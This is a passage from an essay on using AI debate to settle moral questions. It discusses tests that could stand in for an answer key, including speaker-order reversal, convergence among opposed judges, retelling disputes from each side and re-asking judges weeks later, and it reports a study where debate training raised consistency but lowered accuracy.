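Even if sincerity helps a debater, it would help someone who believes a falsehood as much as someone who believes the truth, and the advantage cancels out if both debaters are sincere. For example, a model trained only on the writings of slave-owners would presumably defend slavery with great conviction.

Other characteristics of the debaters affect the result. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), pairs of models with different personas argued about everyday relationship dilemmas. Some persona traits influenced both the models' initial opinions and how the debates ended.

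### Tests that could replace an answer key

Without an answer key, researchers can test whether a moral verdict has the properties a correct one should have. For example, they can reverse the order of the speakers, as Kovařík and Carey suggested, and check whether the verdict stays the same, though this is only a weak test.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found that a model can become more consistent without judging better. They trained a small Google model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight competing arguments at a time, then judged them in pairs, in both orders. Training rewarded the arguments that won and treated a preference that changed with the order as a tie. After training, reversing the two options changed the model's verdicts on ambiguous moral questions 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at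 choosing the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The model had learned to write more decisively, using "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often.

The fables are an imperfect check because knowing what a fable teaches is different from knowing what is right. False moral views can survive a change in speaking order. For example, a judge who believes that wives must obey their husbands will decide for the husband whoever speaks first. The judge in the 2025 debates would also have done well on the speaking-order test if it was only voting for its existing opinions.

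Researchers could instead look for agreement among judges who began on opposite sides. They would have to collect the verdicts privately, since people in groups sometimes agree to things they don't believe. They would also need the debaters to swap sides, because one debater's skill could produce the agreement. If 80% of judges end up agreeing with a debater whatever he defends, two judges who began on opposite sides and decide independently will both finish on his side 64% of the time. If judges still converge on the same answer after the swap, his skill can't be the explanation.

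A false view can pass this test when the judges share an assumption. Suppose two judges in 1820 disagree about whether a cotton mill should employ eight-year-olds. One is thinking of the families' income and the other of the schooling the children would miss. A debater proves that the local school teaches nothing, and both judges conclude that the mill should employ the children, because neither gives any weight to the children's suffering. The opposing debater could have raised that suffering, but a debater who wants to win has little reason to use an argument that won't move either judge.

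Consistency across related cases is a more demanding test. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also gave their model everyday disputes told from each person's point of view, to see whether it would side with whoever was telling the story. It did so in 44.0% of cases after training, barely down from 45.3% before. Retelling the story from the other person's side revealed a fault that reversing the options had missed. But a model could pass this test too by always siding with the older person.

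A view that consists of one simple rule is especially easy to apply consistently. Someone who thinks that only beings capable of reasoning matter morally can apply this to animals, newborn babies and people with severe dementia without contradicting himself. Someone who weighs several considerations against one another will probably look less consistent, so a test of consistency favours the simple rule even when her view is closer to the truth.

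The remaining test is to ask the judges again several weeks later. This would expose verdicts that depended on a good performance or on pressure to agree, like those of the groups in the 2022 experiment. Researchers could also ask the judges to apply the argument to a new case. Only 22% of Trouche and colleagues' students solved the puzzle about Linda alone, but after discussing it in groups, 39% solved two new versions alone. This suggests that some had understood the argument and not just gone along with the group.

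Prejudices are among the most stable beliefs people have. Someone whose family taught him that certain castes are impure will probably still think so next month. True conclusions may not last. A judge who accepts Singer's argument may give it up within weeks because acting on it is expensive and none of his friends agree, but that wouldn't be evidence that Singer was wrong.

Passing several tests is better evidence than passing one only if different false views fail different tests. A firm prejudice that most judges share could easily pass all four. Suppose a verdict has an even chance of being right, and that 90% of right verdicts and 60% of wrong ones pass any given test. A verdict that passes one test then has a 60% chance of being right. If the tests are independent, a verdict that passes all four has about an 84% chance. But if every verdict that passes one test also passes the others,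 the chance stays at 60%.

Nobody knows the real percentages for moral questions. Researchers could estimate them for subjects with known answers, such as physics, by counting how many wrong verdicts pass each test. Those estimates might be too optimistic for ethics, where no experiment can correct a mistake that a whole society shares.
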